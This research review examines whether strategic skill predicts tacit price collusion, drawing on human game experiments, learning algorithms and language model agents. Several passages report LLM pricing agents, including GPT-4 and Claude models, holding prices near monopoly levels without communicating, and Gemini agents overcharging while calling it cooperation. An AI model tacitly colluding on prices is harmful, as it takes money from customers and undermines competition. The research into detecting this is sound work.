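Intelligence tests measure strategic capability only indirectly. An experiment at Virginia Commonwealth University tested some components of strategic capability separately and found much weaker effects. In the first session, 92 undergraduates played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a repeated pricing game with a high, a medium and a low price. Both games continued with probability 0.93 after each round, which was high enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. A week later, 87 of the students returned for tests of planning, strategic reasoning, patience, trust, altruism and other traits.

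The planning test was a decision tree in which the best first move depended on what the player would do later. Passing it did not predict behavior in either repeated game. The test closest to opponent modeling asked players to find the best reply to an opponent who had one obviously best move, and passing it did not predict behavior in either game. Altruism, measured by how much of $20 a person gave to a children's charity, did not predict how often a pair cooperated.

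A simpler test of strategic skill predicted cooperation better. Replacing a player who missed an obviously best move in a one-shot game with one who found it raised mutual cooperation by 7 percentage points in the pricing game and 17 in the prisoner's dilemma. This result weakened when the researchers combined the two players' scores in other ways. Patience and gender had more reliable effects, with patient players and men cooperating more often.

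Another result counts against the capability hypothesis. In a test of basic rationality, students chose between two lotteries, one of which was plainly better. Those who chose the better one were more likely to be the first to break off mutual cooperation. This was the only link between a trait and an individual's behavior that remained statistically significant in both games after a strict correction for multiple testing.

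These null results are informative because the experiment measured planning and strategic skill directly and included a pricing game. But the sample was small, and each skill score came from a single choice that a student could get right by luck. Noise like this tends to make real effects look smaller. Proto and colleagues may also have found a larger effect because intelligence helps people stick to a strategy, an ability that neither the planning test nor the best-reply test measured. If so, the human evidence is stronger for general ability as a predictor of cooperation than for the narrower skills that make up strategic capability.

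### Knowing how able the other player is

Skilled players may cooperate less when they know that their partner is less skilled. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) found that disclosing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. More intelligent players trusted their partner less when that partner had a lower score. Their distrust was reasonable, since Proto and colleagues found that less intelligent partners were more likely to defect after a successful round.

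In the battle of the sexes, disclosing differences in intelligence disrupted coordination when the two roles paid similar amounts, because the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred. When the roles were more unequal, the more intelligent players conceded. Disclosure therefore affected how players divided the gains as well as whether they could cooperate.

Proto and colleagues had earlier told participants in two sessions their own score and the session's average, and cooperation in those sessions looked much the same as in the others. The kind of information may matter, because participants learn little about a particular partner from an average, but seeing that partner's own score can make the partner look unreliable.

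For pricing agents, the equivalent information would be which model a rival uses. If agents respond as these players did, two equally capable agents could collude without knowing anything about each other, but a capable agent that learns its rival is weak might expect erratic prices and stop trying to collude. Testing an agent only against copies of itself would not reveal this.

### Managers and price wars

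Evidence from managers is closer to the pricing problem. Fish and colleagues summarize a study by Han, Huffman and Liu (2024), who asked managers open-ended questions about pricing and compared the answers with the managers' cognitive skill. Managers with high skill favored keeping prices high, while those with low skill favored undercutting competitors and overestimated how profitable it would be. In practice, the less skilled managers persistently set lower prices, fought more price wars and earned lower profits.

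The capability hypothesis predicts this result. As Fish and colleagues point out, the study cannot show whether a preference for undercutting caused the lower prices, because cognitive ability might affect pricing in some other way. The correlation also does not show that the skilled managers were colluding, since managers who overestimate the gains from undercutting may price below the competitive level.

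Skilled pricing may also involve restraint. *The impact of cognitive style, entrepreneurial attitudes and gender* found that people with an analytical cognitive style were less likely to answer a competitor's price cut with one of their own. This could make collusion easier if they ignore only the first cut, since that can keep a misunderstanding from starting a price war, much as waiting for a second defection worked well in the noisy prisoner's dilemma. It could make collusion harder if they never respond, because rivals then have a reason to keep undercutting.

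Misunderstandings of this kind seem common. London Business School's *Price wars and the managers who start them* describes a survey of nearly 4,000 people at companies in the United States, Asia and Europe, in which 83 percent blamed competitors for falling prices. The article argues that psychological biases often cloud managers' judgment of what their rivals are doing. In the experiment by Dreber and colleagues, players who attributed a partner's unexpected defection to error cooperated more when a cooperative equilibrium existed.

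Anticipating competitors can also help a seller take business from them. In *Strategic Intelligence*, Nagel and coauthors (2017) measured people's ability to solve abstract problems and their ability to anticipate and preempt competitors, then had them compete for cash in a market designed to give nobody an advantage. Both abilities predicted profit. In that market, high profit was a sign of beating rivals rather than cooperating with them, so a skill that predicts profit need not predict collusion.

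The two abilities overlap. *How Cognitive Skills Affect Strategic Behavior* (Gill, Knepper and colleagues, 2024) found that analytical intelligence was a main driver of how many steps ahead people reason about one another's choices. Proto and colleagues review earlier experiments in which more intelligent players also moved faster toward the equilibrium in games with only one. This tendency would work against collusion in a market with a known last period.

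### From a prisoner's dilemma to a market

Cooperation is easier to recognize in a prisoner's dilemma than in a market. The students had only one cooperative move, while sellers must settle on one of many prices above the competitive level without discussing it. The battle of the sexes suggests how ability might help with this problem. High-scoring groups took turns over 10 percent more often in that game, while low-scoring groups were more likely to repeat the same unequal outcome.

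The temptation to defect was also weaker in the experiment by Proto and colleagues than in the test market. A student who defected against a cooperating partner earned 50 instead of 48, a gain of 4 percent, while a seller that undercuts the monopoly price gains 22 percent. If the two intelligence groups differed in how well they resisted the smaller temptation, that difference could matter more in a market, although a larger temptation might also lead some of the more intelligent players to defect.

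No customers lost money when the students cooperated, so the weak relationship between giving and cooperation does not show whether people who care about strangers would overcharge them. Testing that would require a repeated pricing game in which the players know that high prices take money from real buyers.

Intelligence scores are also hard to translate into scores for AI models. In people, the Raven score predicted who would stick to a profitable arrangement despite the temptation to break it. A language model's score on a mathematics benchmark may not measure this consistency. A model could solve hard problems and still abandon its pricing plan halfway through a long run, whereas a simple program that plays grim trigger applies its rule in every round.

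## Learning algorithms: high prices without foresight or goodwill

A learning algorithm can find a retaliation rule by trial and error, so a firm does not have to write one into its pricing software. Such algorithms help to separate the effects of skill from those of kindness, because each one described here maximizes only its own firm's profit. Concern for rivals or customers therefore cannot explain its prices.

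### How Q-learning sets a price

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, one of the simplest learning methods. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can face and a column for every price it can charge. In the main experiment, a situation is the pair of prices the two firms charged last period. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the discounted profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation.

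In every period the program takes three steps:

1. It finds the row for last period's prices and charges the price with the highest Q, or sometimes a random price.
2. It observes its profit and both firms' new prices, which determine the next row.
3. It updates the cell it has just used: new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next row).

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets. The term with δ accounts for future profits. Rows in which the rival also charges less have low estimates, so if a price cut tends to lead to those rows, the estimate for the price cut gradually falls too. The program has no model of the rival and never forecasts its next price. Over time, the program chooses prices at random less often, and eventually it almost never does.

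### What the programs learned

Two copies of the program set prices against each other in 1,000 separate runs, each lasting until neither copy's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. The average Δ was 0.85. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 when Calvano and colleagues varied the learning rate and how quickly random exploration faded.

They then took control of one program for a single period and made it undercut the other. If both had settled on a price of 1.78, the rival cut its own price to about 1.54 in response, and most punishments ended within five to seven periods. The punishment made undercutting unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. After a small forced cut, both programs charged even less in the next period, which is hard to explain as a simple drift back to the old price.

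The programs priced close to the competitive level when retaliation could not work. When δ was 0.35, just below the grim-trigger threshold of 0.39, Δ fell to 0.16. Most of that could come from rounding, because the competitive price was not one of the 15 options and the next price up gives a Δ of about 0.12. Programs with no memory of past prices also made only modest extra profits.

Collusion therefore requires neither kindness nor humanlike strategic reasoning. The programs did have one strategic skill, however, which was responding well to their rival. After training, they earned on average only 0.2 percent less than they would have with the best possible reply.

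This skill was specific to one partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. The strategies can also be very simple. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful Q-learners followed a win-stay lose-shift rule, repeating a choice after a good result and switching after a bad one.

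Economists dispute whether such results show learned collusion or an artifact of training. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Algorithmic collusion* that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible by design.

In the original experiment, the size of the price cut with which a program punished its rival for undercutting predicted collusion much better than general success at optimizing did. Across the training settings, the size of this cut had a correlation of 0.76 with Δ, while the share of runs in which both programs played a best reply had a correlation of only 0.12.

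### Do more sophisticated learners collude more?

Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) argue in *Collusion by mistake* that greater sophistication can make pricing programs more competitive. They began with a prisoner's dilemma between two Q-learners that could not remember past moves and so could not punish defection. If the programs kept exploring at a constant rate, they did not learn to cooperate. If exploration faded too quickly, they could get stuck cooperating because they never found out that defecting paid more.

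The two-price version of the test market shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has no memory and estimates only the current profit from each price. Its estimates start at 0.337 for the high price and 0.223 for the low price, which is what each price earns when both firms charge it, so the program charges the high price. If it tries the low price while its rival charges the high one, it earns 0.368, but with a learning rate of 0.1 its estimate for the low price rises only to 0.238. It needs 15 such trials before that estimate exceeds 0.337. These take about 300 periods if the program picks a price at random in one period out of ten, and about 30,000 if it does so in one period out of a thousand. If it stops picking prices at random before then, it never learns to undercut its rival.

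Abada and colleagues then simulated a market in which firms choose how much to produce and can see last period's price. They compared Q-learners whose exploration rate fell to a final level of 0.1, 1 or 10 percent. Programs that explored more cooperated less. The researchers also tested three other algorithms:

- Reinforce adjusts its strategy directly and has a memory.
- Exp3 shifts probability toward choices that have earned more and has no memory.
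- An actor-critic program uses one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate their value.

The apparent collusion disappeared with these algorithms, and the actor-critic program consistently earned more than a Q-learner when the two competed. A firm would therefore have a reason to replace a colluding Q-learner with a better algorithm, which would tend to restore competition. Abada and colleagues suggest that a firm's choice of an overly simple algorithm might itself be a sign of tacit collusion.

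"Sophistication" only loosely describes how these programs differ. Exp3 has no memory of a rival's past behavior, so its failure to collude is weak evidence about the effect of greater skill.

Other advanced learners do collude. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested soft actor-critic programs, which use neural networks and control their own exploration, in a two-firm market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The programs could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning. But they were less reliable, with punishment making undercutting unprofitable in only 36 percent of the cases tested. In the other cases, the gain from undercutting was usually just hundredths of a percent.

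*Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing* reports a Δ of 0.69 for another neural-network method, DDPG, when both programs changed prices at the same time. Collusion fell by 48 percent when they changed prices at different times, though neither program was less sophisticated.

### Seven learners in one market

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared seven learning algorithms, none of them a Q-learner, as a baseline for their work on language models. Competition is tougher in their market than in the test market. Two firms sell identical products that cost 0.10 to make, and all 1,000 customers buy from the cheaper firm if its price is at most 0.36. If the prices are equal, the firms split the customers. The firms choose from 21 prices, and the three lowest, up to 0.126, count as competitive.

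Each algorithm competed against itself and each of the others, which made 28 pairings. Each pairing ran ten times for 10 million periods, and 25 of the 28 ended at competitive prices.

| Algorithm | What it learns from | Pairings that ended competitive |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | Its own profit | 7 of 7 |
| BM-RM | Its own profit | 7 of 7 |
| UCB | Its own profit | 5 of 7 |
| PPO | Its own profit over many periods, with the rival's price visible | 5 of 7 |
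| FTRL | What every price would have earned | 7 of 7 |
| Full-information regret matching | What every price would have earned | 7 of 7 |
| Weighted fictitious play | A forecast of the rival's price based on its recent prices | 6 of 7 |

Prices stayed highest when both sellers used UCB, a simple rule that picks the price with the best average profit so far, after adding a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. The final price was 0.93 on a scale where 0 is cost and 1 is the price ceiling. Each seller could have nearly doubled its profit by undercutting the other. This is collusion under the broad definition but not the strict one, because no punishment held the price up.

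Two copies of UCB may tend to try the same prices at the same time. Each would then see what a price earns only when its rival charges it too, so the price ceiling would look best. Earlier work makes this plausible. *Frontiers* studied sellers that ignore their rivals when experimenting with prices. It found that prices can reach the monopoly level when the experiments give clear results, but tend toward the competitive level when the results are noisy. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) found that many textbook methods for running such experiments can lead to prices that look collusive.

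PPO, a policy-gradient method, adjusts its pricing rule in whatever direction has raised its total profit. Although it aims for long-run profit, it ended at competitive prices against five of the seven algorithms, including itself. The exceptions were UCB, with a final price of 0.25 on the same scale, and weighted fictitious play, with 0.46.

Identical products alone do not explain PPO's low prices. Calvano and colleagues found a Δ above 0.77 even for Q-learners selling perfect substitutes, and Bichler and colleagues report that PPO also moved toward the competitive price when the products differed.

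### Why learning from regret lowers prices

Several of these algorithms work by reducing regret, the extra profit a seller could have made by charging different prices while its rival's prices stayed the same. External regret compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. Swap regret, a stricter measure, compares the profit from each price the seller used with what the best replacement for that price would have earned in the same periods. An algorithm has no regret, in either sense, if its average regret per period shrinks toward zero.

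Low external regret does not rule out high prices. Suppose two sellers always match each other's price, which is a quarter of the way from cost to the ceiling half the time, halfway a quarter of the time, and at the ceiling the rest of the time. Each seller earns a quarter of monopoly profit on average. A seller that always charged just under the lowest of these prices would win every customer but earn about the same profit. Always charging just under the middle price would win the customers half the time, and just under the ceiling a quarter of the time, again for about the same average profit. No fixed price does better, so neither seller has any external regret, even though the average price is halfway from cost to the ceiling.

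Swap regret includes the gains a seller missed by not undercutting its rival. Whenever a seller charged the ceiling price, it shared the customers with its rival, but a slightly lower price would have won them all.

A seller charging the highest price in use can make sales only when its rival charges that price too. If that price is k steps above cost, a tie earns each seller k/2 steps of profit per customer, while charging one step less earns k − 1. Undercutting is therefore more profitable when k is greater than 2. A no-swap-regret learner gives up the highest price, then the next highest for the same reason, and so on until prices are within two steps of cost. Bichler and colleagues cite *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) for the formal result that two such learners end up in the competitive region.

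Algorithms learn faster with full information. Given the demand rule and its rival's price, a seller can calculate what all 21 prices would have earned, while a seller given only its own profit learns mainly about the price it charged. Pairs of full-information algorithms reached competitive prices within 10,000 periods, while pairs with no such algorithm took a median of about 640,000.

### Hindsight and foresight

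Calculations of regret hold the rival's past prices fixed, so they leave out retaliation. As an algorithm gets better at reducing regret, it gets better at finding price cuts that would have been profitable if the rival had not reacted. This skill should lower prices, while the ability to foresee retaliation should raise them.

The claim about hindsight is well supported. A proof covers the market with identical products, and the full-information algorithms behaved as predicted in all but one of their pairings.

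The evidence for the claim about foresight is weaker and comes mainly from experiments in which collusion nearly vanished when Calvano and colleagues reduced δ or removed the programs' memory. Those changes affected the programs' objectives and the information available to them, not their skill. PPO and the actor-critic program that Abada and colleagues tested are also designed to pursue long-run reward, yet they mostly competed. A program can pursue long-run profit without being able to predict how its rival will respond. If it learns from experience, it can discover that undercutting brings retaliation only if its rival already retaliates, and neither program does so at the start of training. None of these experiments measured how accurately a program predicted its rival's response.

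These results do not fit the general claim that more skilled agents collude more. A tester who measured only how quickly a program found profitable prices might rank the risks in the wrong order, since the full-information algorithms were the fastest to compete and two copies of UCB overcharged because they missed an obvious gain. The results still allow a narrower hypothesis, that agents collude more when they are better at anticipating retaliation. Language models could differ from these programs in this skill, because they can know about price wars before they set their first price.

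### German gasoline stations

The best-known field evidence comes from a study of German gasoline stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), which Frick summarizes. When nearby competitors adopted pricing software, their average margins rose by almost a third. Margins did not change significantly when a station adopted it alone. The increase therefore seems to have come from the way the programs interacted, since software that was simply better at setting prices should have helped a lone adopter too.

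The study measured neither the programs' strategic skill nor their disposition, so it cannot show which of the two predicts collusion. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works.

The timing does not reveal the mechanism either. Margins took a couple of years to rise, and stations changed prices about once an hour. At that pace, a million periods of Q-learning would take 114 years, and the 50,000 periods that Frick's programs needed would take about six. The stations' software may have learned faster or been trained beforehand. Their managers may also have learned to keep prices high, since Frick notes that in earlier research, collusion between people took a similar amount of time.

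## Language models pricing without communication

Unlike the learning programs, a language model has been trained on text about price wars and cartels, and it can draw on that text from the first period. If strategic skill drives collusion, more capable models should keep prices higher than less capable ones, even when they can only post prices. Several experiments allow a rough comparison, although none was designed for it.

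### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2

In late 2023 and early 2024, Fish and colleagues gave five models the test with no rival, and only GPT-4 passed. The best price for a lone seller in this market is about 1.80. It is below 1.92 because customers who leave the seller's product can't switch to a second one from the same seller. After the first 100 periods, GPT-4 earned 99 percent of the maximum profit in nearly every period. GPT-3.5 settled on a price in only one run, and that price was wrong. Claude Instant settled on a wrong price in all three runs, and Llama 2 Chat 13B could not keep to the required answer format.

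GPT-4 succeeded partly because it kept notes, writing down plans and insights in each period for its next turn. All 12 runs reached the best price when the agent kept these notes. Only 6 of 12 did when the researchers erased them, so the test measures a model together with its memory.

Only GPT-4 went on to the main two-firm experiment, which had 21 runs for each of two sets of instructions. It priced above the competitive level under both. One set repeated the goal of long-run profit, and pairs given it earned close to the monopoly profit and sometimes charged more than the monopoly price. The other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and pairs given it charged 1.69 on average, with a Δ of about 0.55.

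The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices for several periods, by less each time. The strict definition of collusion requires a pattern like this. The evidence is weaker than that of Calvano and colleagues, who forced one program to undercut, because these agents chose their prices themselves.

The study does not show that collusion emerged as models became more capable. GPT-4 colluded, but GPT-3.5 could not price and never competed against anyone. Screening out models that cannot price is good practice, but here it left GPT-4 as the only model whose collusion the researchers could measure.

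In their later test, GPT-5.2 was given the same long-run-profit instructions and a high reasoning setting. Its average Δ was 0.43, well below GPT-4's near-monopoly profit. The median profit gives a Δ of 0.60, so a few poor runs pulled the average down. The agents' memory system had also changed since the GPT-4 test. Even so, OpenAI's models did not get better at keeping prices up in this market over two years, and if anything they got worse.

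Fish and colleagues also told some agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price stayed at 1.69. The agents may have understood repeated play. An impatient seller has more reason to undercut, but the instruction named no discount factor, and any δ above 0.39 would still have supported the monopoly price.

### Nine models in one market

Lee and Park compared nine models in this market, more than anyone else. Three were proprietary and six were open, meaning anyone can download them. Each model competed against copies of itself for 300 periods. Half of the runs used a prompt about long-run profit, and the other half used the same prompt with an added statement that a lower price may attract the competitor's customers. In the table, a number such as 7B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

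| Model | Two-firm runs | Published Δ, two firms | Corrected Δ, two firms | Published Δ, three firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 10 | −0.30 | −0.69 | −0.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 6 | −0.82 | −1.29 | −0.68 |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | −0.89 | −1.38 | no data |
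| Qwen-2.5 32B | 10 | −1.13 | −1.67 | −0.59 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 6 | −2.20 | −2.90 | −1.57 |

The two-firm scores need a correction because the paper gives the wrong benchmark profits. It lists 0.183 for competition and 0.316 for monopoly, but the demand formula gives 0.223 and 0.337 at the same prices. The scores themselves show the error. The highest Δ in any single round is 1.161, although no pair of firms can earn more than the monopoly profit. That is exactly where the true monopoly profit falls on the published scale:

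(0.3375 − 0.183) / (0.316 − 0.183) = 1.16.

On the same scale, two firms that charge the competitive price score 0.30 instead of 0. Δ is linear in profit, so the averages can be converted directly. The three-firm benchmarks are nearly right, so those scores can be kept.

After the correction, none of the open models earned more than the competitive profit on average in the two-firm market. GPT-5 earned only modestly more. With the long-run-profit prompt alone, its corrected Δ is 0.42, almost the same as the 0.43 that Fish and colleagues found for GPT-5.2. On the corrected scale, adding a third firm clearly weakened collusion only for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas Lee and Park report that it weakened collusion in all three proprietary models. GPT-5's score hardly changed, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose slightly.

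The table only partly supports the capability hypothesis. The most advanced models are at the top and small open models are below them, but the three Qwen models, which come from one developer and one generation, do not follow this pattern. The 14B model scored higher than the 7B model, but the 32B model scored lower than both. The 32B model ran in a compressed form that stores its parameters less precisely, which may have reduced its ability. With three firms, the three Qwen models scored within 0.14 of each other.

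Size is an imperfect measure of strategic skill, so the Qwen results do not refute the hypothesis. All three models also scored below zero, so their order is weak evidence about collusion.

### The floor effect

A seller that earns less than the competitive profit has usually made a mistake. In a typical round, Qwen-2.5 32B sold at almost exactly cost. When the prompt mentioned attracting the competitor's customers, each firm run by Llama-3.1 8B lost about 0.23 in a typical round, roughly as much as a competitive seller would have earned. Neither model had to price this low, since a firm can make a profit even when its rival sells at cost.

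Models like these create a floor effect. They price too poorly for the experiment to show whether they would collude, but their low scores still count in any comparison of capability and Δ. On the corrected scale, the three proprietary models average about 0.39 and the six open models about −1.34. More than three quarters of that gap lies below the competitive level, and that part reflects pricing competence rather than collusion.

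The experiment also made the task harder than necessary. The agents saw only the last round's prices and their own total profit so far. The prompt did not give the unit production cost, and the agents kept no notes. GPT-4 had been given its costs and data from up to 100 past periods, and it had kept notes. Without the notes, it failed half the time even with no rival. Some of the open models might have priced sensibly with the same help.

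One remedy is to count every negative score as zero, but six models then tie at the bottom, leaving only the three proprietary models as evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in both markets, as the capability hypothesis predicts. But with three firms and the competition-oriented prompt, Haiku scored higher than Sonnet (0.35 versus 0.31, each an average of three runs). GPT-5, the flagship of its family, also scored below Sonnet, a mid-range model in its own family. Lee and Park suggest that training or alignment, rather than reasoning quality, explains which models collude.

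### Four cheap models

Lee reduced differences in capability by using only cheap models with minimal reasoning. Each market had four firms, all running the same model for 200 periods, and each market ran 20 times. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Lee counted a market as settled if prices changed in at most five of its last 50 periods.

| Model | Mean Δ | Median Δ | Mean price | Runs that settled |
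|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 0.87 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 0.13 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | −0.34 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |

Two cheap models with almost no reasoning captured more than 70 percent of the gain from monopoly, so advanced reasoning is not necessary for high prices.

GPT-5 nano's score also reflects a lack of competence, but this time the agents mostly overcharged. In 14 of its 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20. The agents' notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to rivals, so prices followed whichever firm had moved last. Gemini made a similar mistake in four runs. Its agents always opened at 3.00, and in those runs the market settled at that price, although each firm earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described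 this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Because of these four runs, buyers in Gemini's markets were worse off on average than under a monopolist.

The contrast between Claude and DeepSeek is harder to explain by incompetence. Claude's agents started at 2.50 in every run, lowered their prices together, and settled on a single price within 10 to 15 periods. DeepSeek's agents kept adjusting their prices, and in half of their runs a series of one-cent cuts brought the price close to the competitive level.

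DeepSeek's agents also seemed the most alert to strategy. The word "undercut" appeared in 68 percent of their notes and "price war" in 53 percent, compared with 13 and 4 percent of Claude's. Early in a run, they responded to 63 percent of new undercuts by cutting their own prices. Written notes are weak evidence of what drives a model's choices, but here the model most attentive to its rivals colluded less.

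Claude and Gemini, on the other hand, rarely retaliated once the market had settled. After period 30, they answered only about one in five new undercuts with a price cut in the next period. A firm that lowered its price could often have kept the extra profit, and a more skilled seller might have noticed this. About two fifths of Claude's agents never changed their price after period 30. Their high prices may come more from a shared opening price and a tendency to leave it unchanged than from fear of punishment. This would be collusion under the broad definition, but probably not under the strict one.

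### Leaders, followers and unstable sellers

Lee also ran markets in which two firms used one model and two used another. The next table covers these markets, with the profit gap in units of Δ.

| Models | Δ | Average Δ of the two single-model markets | Model that earned more, and gap | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | Claude, by 0.07 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | DeepSeek, by 0.28 | 14 of 20 |
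| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | DeepSeek, by 0.12 | 16 of 20 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | Gemini, by 0.35 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | Claude, by 0.57 | 3 of 20 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | −0.11 | 0.04 | DeepSeek, by 0.74 | 2 of 20 |

Gemini acted as the price leader. It opened highest and stopped cutting while prices were still high, so prices across the market tended to settle higher when it was present. However, Gemini did not benefit from leading. In the markets with DeepSeek, Gemini's firms charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek's charged 1.79. Gemini seldom responded to being undercut, so DeepSeek kept its advantage. Economists have long described human markets in which the price leader earns less than the firms that price just below it.

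Two GPT firms kept almost any market from settling. They moved their prices slightly toward their rivals' in each period, the rivals reacted, and the adjustments never ended. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without it. When each of the four firms ran a different model, Δ averaged 0.02, and half of the runs ended near the competitive level.

The six differences between mixed and single-model markets in the table are only suggestive, because none is statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The evidence on profits is stronger, because the same ranking (DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini, GPT) holds in every pairing.

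These results make it harder to say what counts as skill. DeepSeek earned the most when competing against different models, but of the three models that could price sensibly, it colluded least with copies of itself. A tester who ranked the models by those earnings would have put DeepSeek first and might have expected it to set the highest prices.

Bichler and colleagues saw similar leading and following in their market for identical products, where prices cannot exceed 0.36. In one run, an agent charged 0.36 throughout the last 100 periods. Its rival matched that price in two thirds of those periods, undercut it by one step in the rest, and earned 66 percent of the profit.

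An opponent that adapts quickly could also end the high price. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a full-information learning algorithm, which stayed just below the model's price and took 71 percent of the profit. After about 200 periods the model stopped holding its high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19. Theory predicts this exploitation when a skilled seller faces one that holds its price.

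### The same model with different information

Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both of the larger comparisons. Its Δ was 0.08 with two firms and 0.19 with three in the experiments by Lee and Park, but 0.79 with four firms in Lee's. Theory predicts the opposite, since collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers. The results most likely differ because of the information the agents received. Lee's agents knew their costs, saw the last 20 periods with their own sales and profits, and kept short notes. The difference of 0.6 or more between these results is as large as many of the differences between models.

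Bichler and colleagues varied the information their agents received. They began with agents much like those of Fish and colleagues, in the same market, where sellers offer slightly different products. They measured prices with an index from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly). The index stayed near 1 whether an agent named a single price or gave a probability for each of 21 prices. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the index, and so did replacing the full history with a summary. The index fell to 0.13 in a version that combined both changes and had agents give probabilities that they revised only every 50 periods. Each version was run five times, and results varied widely between runs.

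The agents' notes also changed with the information they received. When agents saw full histories and rival prices, 96 to 99 percent of their notes discussed the rival, compared with only 3 to 6 percent when they saw summaries and rival prices were hidden. An agent that cannot observe its rival has little use for skill at predicting what the rival will do, so a strategic test that supplies full information may overstate the collusion risk from an agent that will lack that information in the market.

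Hiding prices is not a reliable remedy, however. In the market for identical products, an agent that could not see its rival's price still raised its own as the rival's rose, because it could tell from its own sales that high prices were profitable.

The same study includes GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model than GPT-5.2. Without reasoning, two agents charged the maximum of 0.36 in almost every period and split the profit equally. With a medium reasoning setting, the lower of the two prices averaged 0.34 at the end of the run, and one seller took 96 percent of the profit. In another run, two reasoning agents with identical information took turns restoring and undercutting a high price, which averaged 0.29. There was only one run of each kind, so the differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that reasoning raises prices. None of these studies covers the strongest models on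 sale at the end of 2026.

### Choosing quantities instead of prices

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Firms collude by limiting output. Lee summarizes two studies of language models in such markets.

Lin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents two products to make, with each firm better at making one of them. Without exchanging messages, the firms divided the market, each withdrawing from the product that its rival could make more cheaply. Competition also pushes firms toward the products they make most cheaply, so specialization alone does not show that the firms held output back. The result therefore does not establish that weak models such as GPT-3.5, which had failed to price as a monopolist in the test by Fish and colleagues, can collude.

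Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same kind of market. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Lee also found that mixing models did not reduce collusion on average, although some combinations in Lee's pricing market did much better or worse than their members did separately.

### Designing a fairer comparison

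Any correlation between capability and collusion across these studies could have other causes. The main ones, with a remedy for each, are as follows.

| Possible cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and post-training (the later training that shapes a model's behavior) | All the models with a positive corrected Δ in Lee and Park's two-firm market are proprietary | Compare models of different sizes within a family, and use several families |
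| Release date | GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are more than two years apart | Compare models from the same release |
| Prompt | One added sentence about attracting customers took Claude Haiku 4.5 from 0.49 to −0.32 | Give every model the same set of prompts |
| Information and memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 scored far higher in Lee's market | State the cost and give every agent the same history and notes |
| Pricing competence | Several open models sold at or below cost | Require each model to find the best price alone first |

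Small numbers of runs are a further problem. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d between two models, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each model needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation of Δ between runs. In Lee's markets σ was about 0.4 for both Gemini and DeepSeek. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would then take 63 runs per model. With Lee's 20 runs, the smallest difference that an experiment could reliably detect is about 0.35. With three runs, as for most models under each of Lee and Park's prompts, it is about 0.9.

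More runs cannot make up for too few models. To be statistically significant, a correlation between skill and Δ has to exceed 0.67 with nine models and 0.99 with three. A convincing study would need perhaps 20 or 30 competent models from at least five families.

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) provides much of what such a study requires. It covers models released between May 2024 and November 2025. In its pricing benchmark, one agent has 100 periods to find profitable prices without knowing demand. A separate test measures how collusively a model prices against a rival. This test includes a competency score for whether the model can handle a similar task with a single clear goal, and a reliability score for how consistent its choices are. Newer models generally did better on both scores, so release date and capability are hard to separate in this set of models as well.

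The pricing benchmark covers planning and exploration but leaves out the skill that theory makes most important, which is predicting how a rival will respond. A fuller study would add the forecasting test and a market with a known last period, and would score every model's cooperativeness. The researchers could then fit an equation such as

Δ = family + prompt + b × skill + c × cooperativeness,

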